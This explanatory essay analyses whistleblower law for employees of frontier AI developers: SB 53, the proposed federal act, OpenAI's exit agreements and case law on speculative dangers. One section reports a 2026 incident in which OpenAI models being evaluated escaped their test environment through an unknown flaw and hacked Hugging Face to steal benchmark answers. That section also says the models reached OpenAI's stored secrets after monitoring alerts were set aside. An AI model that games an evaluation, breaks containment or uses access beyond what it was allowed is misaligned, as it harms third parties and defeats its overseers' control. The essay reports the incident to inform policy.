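# Whistleblower protection for people inside frontier AI companies

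## What whistleblower protection does and why AI companies are a hard case

Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers from punishing workers for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. Workers usually report to a public authority or to someone senior in the company. A worker who is punished for reporting can typically sue or complain to a government agency, and may win compensation or get the job back. Legislators pass these laws because employees often learn of misconduct long before outsiders do, and most have a good deal to lose by reporting it.

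These laws are hard to apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Much of what worries their staff has not happened yet and may not be illegal if it does. The people who know most about it have usually signed confidentiality agreements.

### The default position of an American employee

In almost every US state, employment is at will by default, which means an employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for any reason or none, unless a law or contract rules out that reason. Having acted in the public interest does not by itself protect the worker. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that no general federal statute protects private-sector workers from retaliation, which covers dismissal, demotion, loss of equity and other punishment for making a report. They have to find a narrower statute or a court-made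 rule that covers their case.

Employees of AI companies also have a legal duty to keep their employer's information confidential. Technology companies commonly require staff to sign nondisclosure agreements, and US courts generally enforce signed contracts unless they violate an important public policy. Trade secret law adds a separate duty, and breaching it can lead to a lawsuit or prosecution. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover an engineer who discloses test results suggesting that a lawful product is dangerous.

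Some of this secrecy deserves protection. The Institute points out that if the law shielded every disclosure about frontier models, a company could acquire a rival's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by hiring someone with access to them. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability might also help others reproduce it. Whistleblower statutes therefore make exceptions to the employer's ordinary rights, and the difficulty in designing them is deciding how far those exceptions should go.

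### Five questions every regime answers

A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields from retaliation. Five things determine whether a report qualifies and how well the law then protects the person who made it.

- What is the concern? Most statutes cover violations of law. Some add serious dangers that break no law.
- Who is reporting? Employees nearly always qualify, contractors and former staff only sometimes.
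- Who receives the report? Regulators and managers are the usual answer. Few statutes extend to journalists or outside safety groups.
- What does the person believe? A good-faith standard asks only for sincerity. A reasonable-belief standard protects a mistaken reporter if someone with the same knowledge could have believed the report.
- What is the remedy? A right to sue may be worth little to someone who has lost shares, a career and several years to litigation.

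A report that fails on one of these usually loses protection altogether, even if it does well on the rest. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical case that makes a good test. A company's safety evaluation finds that its new model, with a little coaxing past its safeguards, can plan and execute cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own employees think anyone could get around, and it publicly misrepresents the test results.

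Suppose an employee confidentially gives the real results to the right government agency, and her concern is sincere and correct. Under a statute that covers only violations of law, she may still have no claim, because it is quite unclear whether the company broke the law. Under a statute that also covers serious dangers, she probably has one, but most statutes of that kind would stop protecting her if she gave the same results to a newspaper.

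*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, is the fullest official attempt to map these choices for AI. It uses the federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 as its framework. The central open question it identifies about eligibility is whether to cover contractors, which should improve accountability but might require developers to build extra reporting channels. It notes that existing laws concentrate on illegal conduct, while a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. It suggests that legislators consider covering a broader range of concerns and borrow the idea of "good faith" reporting from cybersecurity. It mentions a company's board or a designated government body as possible recipients of reports, and argues that a clear procedure helps protect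 trade secrets as well as whistleblowers.

A footnote leaves out both enforcement and nondisclosure agreements, though it calls them essential. This is a large omission because it excludes the question of remedies and the contract problem that put AI whistleblowing in the news.

The report's treatment of company policies also drew an objection. Commenting on an earlier version, Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned against any suggestion that a danger must also violate company policy before a worker may report it, because a company could then reduce its exposure by writing weaker policies. They pointed out that existing danger-based laws apply according to how serious and how likely the risk is. The final report kept the reference to company policies. The reference reads more naturally as an example than as a condition, but a legislator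 who copied it into a statute would create the incentive that Bullock and Arnold describe.

### Why governments want insiders as a source

Evidence about a frontier model starts out inside the company that built it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outsiders mostly do not know which data went into training, what safety problems came up during development, or how the model did on internal tests. According to the report, companies have legitimate reasons, including security, for withholding some of this information. Still, they have volunteered little. Bommasani and colleagues cite an index that scored 14 major developers on openness in 2024. The average score was 34% for training data, 31% for measures to reduce risk, and 15% for the effects of models once in use.

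California now requires some disclosure by law. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. These summaries are hard to check. Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a public product leaves traces regulators can follow, such as user complaints, press coverage and independent research. A model that only employees use leaves no such traces. The state doesn't receive the underlying test data, and SB 53 gives it no independent way to verify the summaries, so officials have to rely on the company's account. An employee who has seen the data could tell them whether the summary is accurate.

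Kwon and Casper are wary of relying heavily on whistleblowing, with good reason. A whistleblower has to recognise a problem, understand why a regulator would care, and accept a risk to their career even where the law offers protection. Officials also can't learn from occasional reports what normal operations look like, which they need to know to spot a departure from them.

Older fields still suggest how much insiders can contribute under favourable conditions. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, uses Justice Department statistics to attribute nearly $53 billion, or around 70%, of the civil fraud money the United States recovered between 1987 and 2023 to whistleblower tips. Bullock and Arnold report that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, has paid more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers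 since 2012. These fields have a developed body of law and cash rewards for people who help enforce it. Frontier AI has little such law and no reward scheme of its own, so these figures are a poor forecast for AI.

Whistleblowers often appear to suffer for speaking up. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries and the years 1978 to 2020. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and in 80% of cases the wrongdoing was still going on. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, a range that reflects incomplete records in some cases. The lists contain only famous cases in which the warning got through, so these figures can't be generalised to all whistleblowers, but they are consistent with what happened in the AI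 industry in 2024.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the open letter

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. According to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, he came to believe that the company's safety procedures rarely slowed anything down. He urged its chief executive, Sam Altman, to "pivot to safety" in 2023, and resigned in April 2024.

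OpenAI's standard paperwork for departing staff included a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper disclosed its terms in Vox that May. According to her report, as quoted by Futurism, the promise lasted for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed would violate it. People who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, called the threat "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported.

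Kokotajlo refused to sign. He valued his equity at roughly $1.7 million, the great majority of what he owned. TIME put it at about $2 million, and *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) put it at nearly $2 million. Refusing kept him free to criticise the company, but it did not free him to reveal what he knew, because he still owed OpenAI the confidentiality he had promised on joining.

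OpenAI backed down within days of the Vox story. It told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled anyone's vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. OpenAI also said it would drop the clause from its standard paperwork and release former staff from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Altman said he had not known about the equity provision and should have. Vox then obtained leaked documents that, Gizmodo reported, carried the signatures of Altman and other senior executives.

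If OpenAI never took back any equity, the clause worked purely as a threat, and so much money was at stake that OpenAI hardly needed to carry it out. OpenAI dropped the clause because of bad publicity. The Institute for Law & AI stresses that the company's apology did not change the law. A court might well have refused to enforce such a contract against a genuine whistleblower, but few people will risk their savings on that. Newer rules, including SB 53's, now limit what these agreements can forbid. Whistleblowers also complained to the SEC in 2024 that OpenAI's agreements unlawfully restricted reports to the government. The company says it has since corrected them.

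On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The letter complains that broad confidentiality agreements stopped the signatories from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be at fault. It also complains that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that troubled the signatories were not yet regulated. These problems need separate remedies. Cancelling the agreements would not stop an employer from dismissing someone for reporting a lawful danger. If the law protected such reports but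 left the agreements in force, a former employee could still be sued for breach.

The signatories addressed their four demands to the companies:

1. Make no agreement that bars criticism over risks, and do not punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has the relevant expertise.
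3. Support a culture in which current and former staff may raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last demand goes furthest. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, people should try it first, but they wanted to keep the option of going to the public until then.

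OpenAI replied that its staff already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. The letter describes no particular incident, an evident weakness that the title of Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points to. It is therefore thin evidence about the safety of OpenAI's models but better evidence about the restrictions themselves, since people bound by confidentiality could not easily have supplied the details.

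### The existing patchwork

American whistleblower law has grown one industry at a time. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts protections in more than fifty federal statutes besides the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers only government employees. Congress protected workers in nuclear energy in 1978, at airlines in 2000 and on Wall Street in 2010, and other statutes cover railway and food production workers. Some of these laws came only after a disaster. The collapse of Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the 2008 financial crisis led to Dodd-Frank. A worker at an AI company can use one of these laws only when the concern falls within its subject, as when the company misleads its investors.

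State law adds some protection. California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, protects employees who report a violation of any law to the government or inside the company. Illinois also protects reports of certain dangers even when no law has been broken. California's SB 53 does the same for some staff of frontier developers, but only for catastrophic dangers. Apart from these statutes, courts in many states bar employers from firing someone for a reason that violates clearly established public policy. Firing someone for whistleblowing often qualifies, but workers can seldom be sure that it will before they speak up.

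In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill covering the industry. Twenty-two organisations wrote in support, arguing in a letter quoted by Grassley's office that insiders' disclosures had often concerned conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". The idea has support in both parties; more than thirty senators belong to a whistleblower protection caucus, according to OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It was still a proposal in August, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen it, citing among other things OpenAI's disputed dismissal of a safety executive that January.

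They also discuss a recent incident in which an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation exploited an unknown vulnerability, broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. They write that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw this coming and warned a government body beforehand.

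## Choosing which concerns to protect

Whether that employee would have been protected depends first on what she was warning about. Legislators can draw on three tests from American statutes. One protects workers who report a violation of law. Another protects those who report a substantial and specific danger, even if it breaks no law. The third, from SB 53, protects those who report a danger that results from a "catastrophic risk".

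### The wording of the three tests

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, uses the violation test. The current text, in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5* (2026), protects an employee who reasonably thinks her report reveals "a violation of state or federal statute" or a breach of a local, state or federal rule. The amount of harm is irrelevant, so the law covers a worker who reports a trivial breach but not one who reports a lethal product that is lawful.

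The federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees, goes further. It protects reports of illegality, serious mismanagement, and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" (U.S. Code, *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*). Section 740 of New York's Labor Law gives private-sector workers similar protection. Under the current text, the employee must reasonably believe that a practice breaks the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*).

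The "or" in that sentence improves on New York's earlier law. The old wording, in BSK's *Old Labor Law Section 740*, protected a report only if the employer's practice actually broke the law and the violation itself created the danger. Now either a violation or a danger is enough, and a worker who makes a reasonable mistake is still protected.

The U.S. Senate's proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect workers who report violations of federal law related to AI. It would also protect those who report "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI "may pose" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill borrows the federal phrase "substantial and specific danger", but the words "may pose" leave more room for uncertain harm, and adding national security covers more kinds of danger. However, reports about a danger must concern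 a failure to respond to it, and an employer could argue that it was already dealing with the danger or had not had time to.

The bill also covers any security lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. This provision sets no minimum level of harm, so an engineer who found poorly secured model weights would not have to predict what a thief might do with them.

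SB 53 has the most demanding wording. According to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", and the danger must be one "resulting from a catastrophic risk". The "specific and substantial danger" requirement is much like New York's, and SB 53 adds the link to catastrophic risk. Only staff responsible for the risk of certain serious incidents can rely on this test.

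### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The definition starts with a "foreseeable and material risk", and SB 53 sets no percentage for either term. The risk can come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so an employee can report on a model the company has never released. The model must contribute materially to the harm but need not be its only cause.

The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A fall in share value does not count as property loss, so an employee cannot meet the $1 billion threshold by predicting that an accident will wipe out the company's market value.

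All of this harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

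SB 53 excludes some risks. One exclusion covers a model's output if people could get substantially the same information from a public source other than a foundation model. An employer could use this against many reports about weapons by arguing that the model only repeated what was in textbooks. That argument is weaker if the model helps with practical steps that textbooks leave out. Another exclusion covers harm involving a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

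The most contentious exclusion is the one for lawful federal activity. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objects that lawful government activity can still be deadly, citing the atomic tests in Nevada. An employee who believed that a lawful military use of her company's model endangered civilians could not rely on SB 53's catastrophic-risk test for protection if she reported it.

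The two parts of SB 53's test also fit together badly. A cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of data and injured nobody would meet the definition of a catastrophic risk, but it is less clearly a danger to "public health or safety", which the employee must also show. A court might well reject a reading that excludes such an attack, since that reading would give the definition's billion-dollar threshold little effect and courts must construe the Act liberally. Until a court decides, an employee worried about purely financial destruction can't be sure of protection.

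### Safety concerns that are now violations

SB 53 also broadened what the violation test covers without changing its wording. The Act created new legal duties for developers, and breaking one violates state law. Any employee may therefore report a breach under section 1102.5, regardless of their job or how small the resulting danger is. The Institute for Law & AI's analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, describes this as the statute's major success on whistleblowing.

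Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It must tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also comply with the safety frameworks they publish, explain any material change to them within 30 days, and not mislead anyone about their compliance.

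These duties partly address the hypothetical case in which a company released a model with flimsy safeguards and misrepresented its test results. An employee could now point to the ban on misleading statements. But the ban concerns catastrophic risk, and the cyberattacks would have caused tens of millions of dollars in damage, far below the billion-dollar threshold. She would have a better claim if the company were a large developer and the false results hid a departure from its own framework, because her report would then concern a broken legal duty, regardless of the size of the danger.

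The duty to follow a framework requires only what the framework itself requires. SB 53 lists ten topics that a large developer must address, including the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight, but it lets the company choose the thresholds and safeguards. This recreates the incentive to promise less that Bullock and Arnold warned about in their comments on the California policy report, because a company that promises less gives its staff less to report.

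The incident-reporting duty is little help to someone who sees an accident coming because, as LawAI points out, most types of critical safety incident require harm that has already occurred. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it.

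### How courts treat harm that has not happened

Judges have more experience applying the phrase "substantial and specific danger", mostly in cases about federal employees. One involved Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police. In December 2003 the Washington Post published an interview in which she said that traffic accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where two officers were often on patrol instead of the recommended four. The Department of the Interior put her on leave three days later and dismissed her the following July.

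The case twice reached the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears many federal employment disputes. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the court restated three factors from its 2008 decision in the same dispute: "the likelihood of harm resulting from the danger", "when the alleged harm may occur" and "the nature of the harm", meaning its potential consequences. Likelihood and timing bear on whether a danger is specific, and the consequences bear on whether it is substantial.

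Chambers's remark about the parkway easily qualified for protection because accidents had already increased and she had identified the cause. Her professional expertise also made her belief more reasonable. The court refused to protect her disclosure of a budget request because the figures showed no particular danger. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011), the Merit Systems Protection Board, which handles such appeals, ordered the department to cancel her removal, more than seven years after it had put her on leave.

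Part of the ruling should help AI workers. The court held that a safety warning does not lose protection just because it involves a disagreement over policy. If other courts follow this, a developer could not defeat a claim merely by describing a model's release as a judgment call on which experts differ.

The court's treatment of uncertain harm is less encouraging. The judges repeated that an employee should get no protection if the danger could cause harm only "under speculative or improbable conditions". Harm likely in the near future counts for much more than harm likely only in the distant future. The court found that employees who won earlier cases had offered evidence of past harm or of detailed circumstances that made harm likely soon.

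According to midpage's case summary of *Standley v. MSPB* (2017), Vaughn Standley, an engineer at the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, objected to cutting the funding of a satellite payload. He warned that the country could lose some of its ability to detect nuclear detonations. The Federal Circuit held that the alleged harm was too speculative to support his claim, despite its potential scale.

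Other employees have won protection for warnings about accidents that might never happen. The Federal Circuit cites a designer of body armour who reported that real mines were far more powerful than the ones the armour was supposed to withstand. It also cites an employee who opposed putting people without the right training in charge of transporting nuclear weapons safely, and whose detailed allegations were enough for her case to proceed. Both employees could say exactly what was wrong and who or what it endangered, even though they couldn't say when a soldier would step on a mine or a convoy would crash.

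An employee who warns only that her company's models may one day escape human control would probably fail this test, because she names no date or mechanism. She would have a better chance if she reported that a specific model had passed a specific test of hacking ability, that colleagues had defeated its safeguards in an afternoon, and that release was a week away. Even then, the court's factors include no rule for how far an enormous harm can make up for a low probability. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) likewise writes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the nature and timing of AI risks may be extremely hard to determine in advance, and that experts' assessments differ widely.

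These rulings do not bind a New York court applying New York's statute. But if Congress passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, judges would very likely consult them, because the bill uses the same phrase.

### Four invented reports

Examples with numbers show how the tests differ. Suppose a member of a large developer's safety staff makes each of the reports below to California's Attorney General. She reasonably believes each report, and as far as she knows, the company has broken no law and has followed its own framework. The middle column assumes that a statute with the federal or New York wording applies to her.

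| What she reports | Violation of law | Substantial and specific danger | SB 53's catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2% chance that the model helps someone make a weapon that kills 5,000 people | No | Doubtful | Arguable |
| Near-certain death or serious injury to 40 people | No | Yes | No |
| 300 deaths spread over many incidents | No | Probably | No |
| A $3 billion cyberattack directed by a human | Probably not | Depends on the target | No |

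The weapon report describes the gravest harm. A 2% chance of 5,000 deaths averages out to 100 deaths, two and a half times the casualties in the 40-person report. But a lawyer for the company would call a 2% chance "improbable", and *Chambers* supports that argument. SB 53 suits the report better in one respect, because its list includes expert help with a weapon and a 2% chance of killing thousands could well be "material". The employee must still show a specific and substantial danger, so the low probability may still be a problem if California's courts read those words as the Federal Circuit does.

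An employee who foresaw 40 near-certain casualties would easily meet the danger test if she could explain how the harm would happen. She would not meet SB 53's test, even if the model's conduct were on the list, because the law requires more than 50. LawAI points out the same result with 49 deaths. She might still qualify, because forecasts are usually ranges and someone whose best estimate is 40 may also see a material risk of more than 50. An employee who is certain of 40 therefore has less protection than one who is unsure.

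The 300 deaths could come from a model that gives dangerous medical advice to unconnected users. The danger test does not require the deaths to happen together, and records of earlier deaths would strengthen the report. SB 53 excludes this case because no single incident causes more than 50 deaths or injuries. Bad medical advice is also missing from SB 53's list of conduct, so the law would not cover the report even if all 300 people died on the same day.

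The cyberattack would cause three times the financial damage SB 53 requires, but SB 53 covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human supervision, and here a human is directing the attack. LawAI notes that the scale of a human-directed attack makes no difference. Under the danger test, an attack on hospitals or the electricity grid would plainly threaten public health or safety, while one that only emptied bank accounts might not. The attack would be illegal, but it hasn't happened yet, so the violation test would be more useful to an employee who had evidence that a customer's attack was already under way.

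The danger test therefore gives the best protection in three of the four cases, while SB 53 may do so only in the weapon case. The bill before Congress would better protect the employee in the cyberattack case because it covers dangers to national security, as long as she could also say that her employer had failed to respond appropriately.

### Foreseeing the Hugging Face breach

The same rules can be applied to a real event, the breach of July 2026. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, according to the company's own account (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had switched off the filters it uses on public products. The test environment had no direct internet access and could install software packages only through an intermediary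 program.

The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the benchmark. They then used stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws to break into its systems, and took test solutions from its production database. OpenAI concluded that the models were going to extreme lengths to pass a narrow test.

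Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report that OpenAI released in August. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. About a month earlier, an internal team had noticed an agent using the message board and had seen agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

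The agents eventually ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. The lasting damage seems to have been limited. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. Alabama's attorney general has since subpoenaed OpenAI.

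Suppose that a member of OpenAI's safety staff had understood these signs in June and told California's Attorney General that the models were likely to break into another company. Because no break-in had happened yet, she would have needed a breach of one of SB 53's duties to meet the violation test. OpenAI's safety framework would have been the best place to look for one. If the company had promised there to halt an evaluation when a model got around its containment, the decision to carry on might have been a violation. Without such a promise, she would probably have had no claim under this test.

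The models' conduct fits the list in SB 53's catastrophic-risk test well, because they evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack. But the intrusion into a software company injured nobody and left little lasting damage, so it fell far below the test's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If the employee had predicted exactly what happened, she would probably have had no protection under this test. She would have had a stronger case if she had argued that a model able to escape and hack at this level could foreseeably attack something much more important, such as a hospital network. The test therefore gives employees in her position a reason to make their warnings more alarming than their evidence warrants.

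The danger test would have suited her better on likelihood and timing, since agents had already reached the internet without permission. Her case would have been weaker on the type of harm, because stolen test answers are not obviously a matter of public health or safety. Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, she could have described the decision not to stop the evaluation as a failure to respond to a danger to public safety or national security, which comes close to the bill's wording. But that bill was not law, and the Whistleblower Protection Act did not cover her. Sayidali and colleagues call her position unclear, which seems to overstate the protection that existing law gives to an accurate forecast of this breach.

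### Reasonable belief and good faith

Most modern statutes require the employee to have a reasonable belief, even if it turns out to be wrong. All of these tests would be useless if the employee had to be right. Under the U.S. Code, a belief is reasonable if a "disinterested observer" who knew the essential facts that the employee knew, or could readily have found out, could reasonably reach the same conclusion. A belief can meet this standard even if other experts disagree with it, which is valuable in a field where experts often disagree.

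Good faith requires only sincerity, so that standard can protect different people than a reasonable-belief standard does. An engineer who misreads a chart and reports a danger, when the correct figures were easy to check, has acted in good faith but may not have had a reasonable belief. Another engineer reports accurate test results because he hates his manager. His belief is reasonable, though the company will dispute his good faith. The federal statute expressly provides that an employee's motive does not disqualify a disclosure.

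Legislators have a good reason to prefer a reasonable-belief standard, even though it looks harder to meet, because it directs the court's attention to the evidence. A good-faith standard gives the employer an incentive to search the employee's messages for signs of a grudge.

SB 53 uses both a good-faith standard and a reasonable-cause standard. Covered staff at large developers may use the company's anonymous internal channel if they believe in good faith that there is a reportable danger or violation, but they need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI points out that an employee could therefore use the channel exactly as the law intends, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 because her belief was sincere but not reasonable enough. Legislators could close this gap by protecting anyone who properly uses the internal channel.

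Commentators sometimes confuse the standards. Luskin writes that a whistleblower under SB 53 would have to show that a risk is foreseeable and material, but the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that it is. She also describes the AI Whistleblower Protection Act as requiring good faith, whereas the bill says "reasonably believes". The difference matters because an employee who makes a reasonable mistake about the size of a risk is still protected. But no belief standard protects a concern that falls outside the definition, even if it is true, such as a prediction of 40 deaths when the definition requires more.

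### How high to set the threshold

There are reasonable arguments for a high threshold. Regulators have little expertise in frontier AI, and many weak reports could keep them from noticing the serious ones. Every report may also reveal something about how a model works or how to misuse it, a risk that is arguably worth taking only when the stakes are high. Numbers such as 50 people and $1 billion also seem to give companies and workers more certainty than a word like "substantial".

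A casualty threshold is a poor way to screen out weak reports because it depends on the size of the harm, not the quality of the evidence. It excludes well-founded reports about smaller disasters but lets through a poorly reasoned warning about human extinction. A requirement of reasonable belief already excludes unfounded reports.

The worry about exposing secrets applies more strongly to public disclosures than to reports to government. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law. Officials must also strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing a report to another part of government. With precautions like these, a lower threshold for confidential reports would expose fairly little.

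Legal certainty is the best of the three arguments, because the danger test is vague. It took more than seven years to establish that Chambers should have kept her job. But SB 53's figures give certainty only about harm that has already happened. An employee has to apply them to a forecast, and nobody can say with confidence whether a new model's failure would injure 30 people or 300. LawAI calls catastrophic risk a "high and difficult-to-calculate bar" and expects it to discourage potential whistleblowers. It adds that the threshold of more than 50 casualties is unprecedented, and that New York protects reports of significant harm to even one person. Luskin expects companies to fight over every qualifying phrase, which would make cases slow and expensive.

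This objection is persuasive, though nobody has yet measured the effect. An employee who is unsure whether the law covers her risks her job if she reports and turns out to be wrong. Careful employees, whose warnings are the most valuable, are also the most likely to notice this uncertainty. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymised annual summaries of employees' reports. These may show whether anyone is using the catastrophic-risk test, but not how many people decided against reporting.

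One way to lower the threshold is to change what the employee must believe. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends considering a proposal to widen the "substantial and specific danger" test to cover a reasonable belief that disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophic incident. She was writing about contractors on a hypothetical government project to build human-level AI, but the idea would work equally well for employees of private developers. An employee would have to explain how disclosure could make a catastrophe less likely, but would no longer have to show that one was likely or imminent.

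The weapon report would easily pass this test, because a regulator who knew about a 2% risk could press for better safeguards. The employee who foresaw the Hugging Face breach would also have a good argument if she reasonably saw an escaped model as a step towards something worse. Whether the 40-casualty report passed would still depend on what the legislator meant by "catastrophic", so the proposal is best as an addition to the ordinary danger test.

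The weakness of the wider test is that it sets almost no minimum for how much a disclosure must reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Nearly any disclosure about safety might reduce that chance by some tiny amount, and an employee could sincerely believe that even publishing details that would help an attacker does so. A legislator could require a meaningful reduction, or apply the wider test only to confidential reports to bodies that can keep secrets and act on them.

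Legislators have more modest options. They could specify that low probability does not by itself disqualify a report, and direct courts to weigh likelihood against severity. That would fill the main gap left by *Chambers* while keeping a phrase that judges already know. California could also protect warnings that a critical safety incident is likely. LawAI criticises the lack of this protection. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control that injures a single person, so employees could report the danger of a much smaller accident without having to predict a catastrophe.

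## Deciding who is protected and what contracts may forbid

Widening the list of reportable dangers helps only the people the law covers. SB 53 covers few of a developer's workers when the danger breaks no law, and those it does cover may have signed contracts that make them think they must keep quiet.

### SB 53's two tiers of employee

Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute, allows any employee of a frontier developer to report a violation of law, and the California Legislature's *SB 53* expressly preserves that right. But only a "covered employee" may report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. *SB 53* defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

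The Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to injury or property damage, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer. This list describes the covered employee's job and doesn't limit what she may report. She may report a catastrophic danger before it causes any harm. The San Francisco Public Press, in a December 2025 investigation of how the bill changed, mistakes the list for a limit on reporting when it says that most safety problems become reportable only after someone has been hurt.

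The meaning of "responsible" is harder to settle. LawAI describes a narrow reading that covers only a company's safety team, or perhaps only the members who work on catastrophic risks. A broad reading would also cover anyone with some responsibility for information security, which could be a substantial share of the workforce.

A biosecurity tester who measures whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is covered on either reading, because assessing that risk is her job. A security engineer who controls access to the model weights is covered only on the broad reading. A product manager who comes across the tester's alarming result in a shared document while planning a launch is probably not covered on either reading, though she has seen the same evidence as the tester. She could argue that she is covered if her job included deciding whether the safeguards were good enough for release.

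The product manager can't safely take the result to the tester or to her own boss, because SB 53's own section protects only disclosures made by covered employees. Her best course would be to look for a violation she could report under section 1102.5, such as the company publishing a misleading account of the test.

Courts have yet to choose between the readings. "Responsible" suggests an assigned duty, which favours the narrow one. But the list of incidents includes the theft of model weights, and security staff seem the obvious people to be responsible for addressing that risk, which supports the broad one. LawAI thinks the language is broad enough that it probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety. That seems the better view, but a security engineer who relied on it could lose her job without protection if a court disagreed.

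The Act's notice rule could reduce this uncertainty. A developer must tell covered employees about their rights, and it may do so by sending each of them a written notice every year and having them acknowledge it. An employee who receives one has good evidence that the company considers her covered. But a developer may instead post a notice in the workplace and give equivalent notice to new and remote staff, and these notices need not identify anyone. A legislator who wanted to keep the job test could require companies to tell each worker whether she is covered.

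The argument for a job test is that people who work on these risks are well placed to judge them, as LawAI acknowledges, so their reports should be better informed. However, the reasonable-cause requirement already screens out uninformed reports. On-call staff handled the alert that preceded the Hugging Face breach, and their protection should not depend on how the company wrote their job descriptions.

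### How contractors came out of the bill

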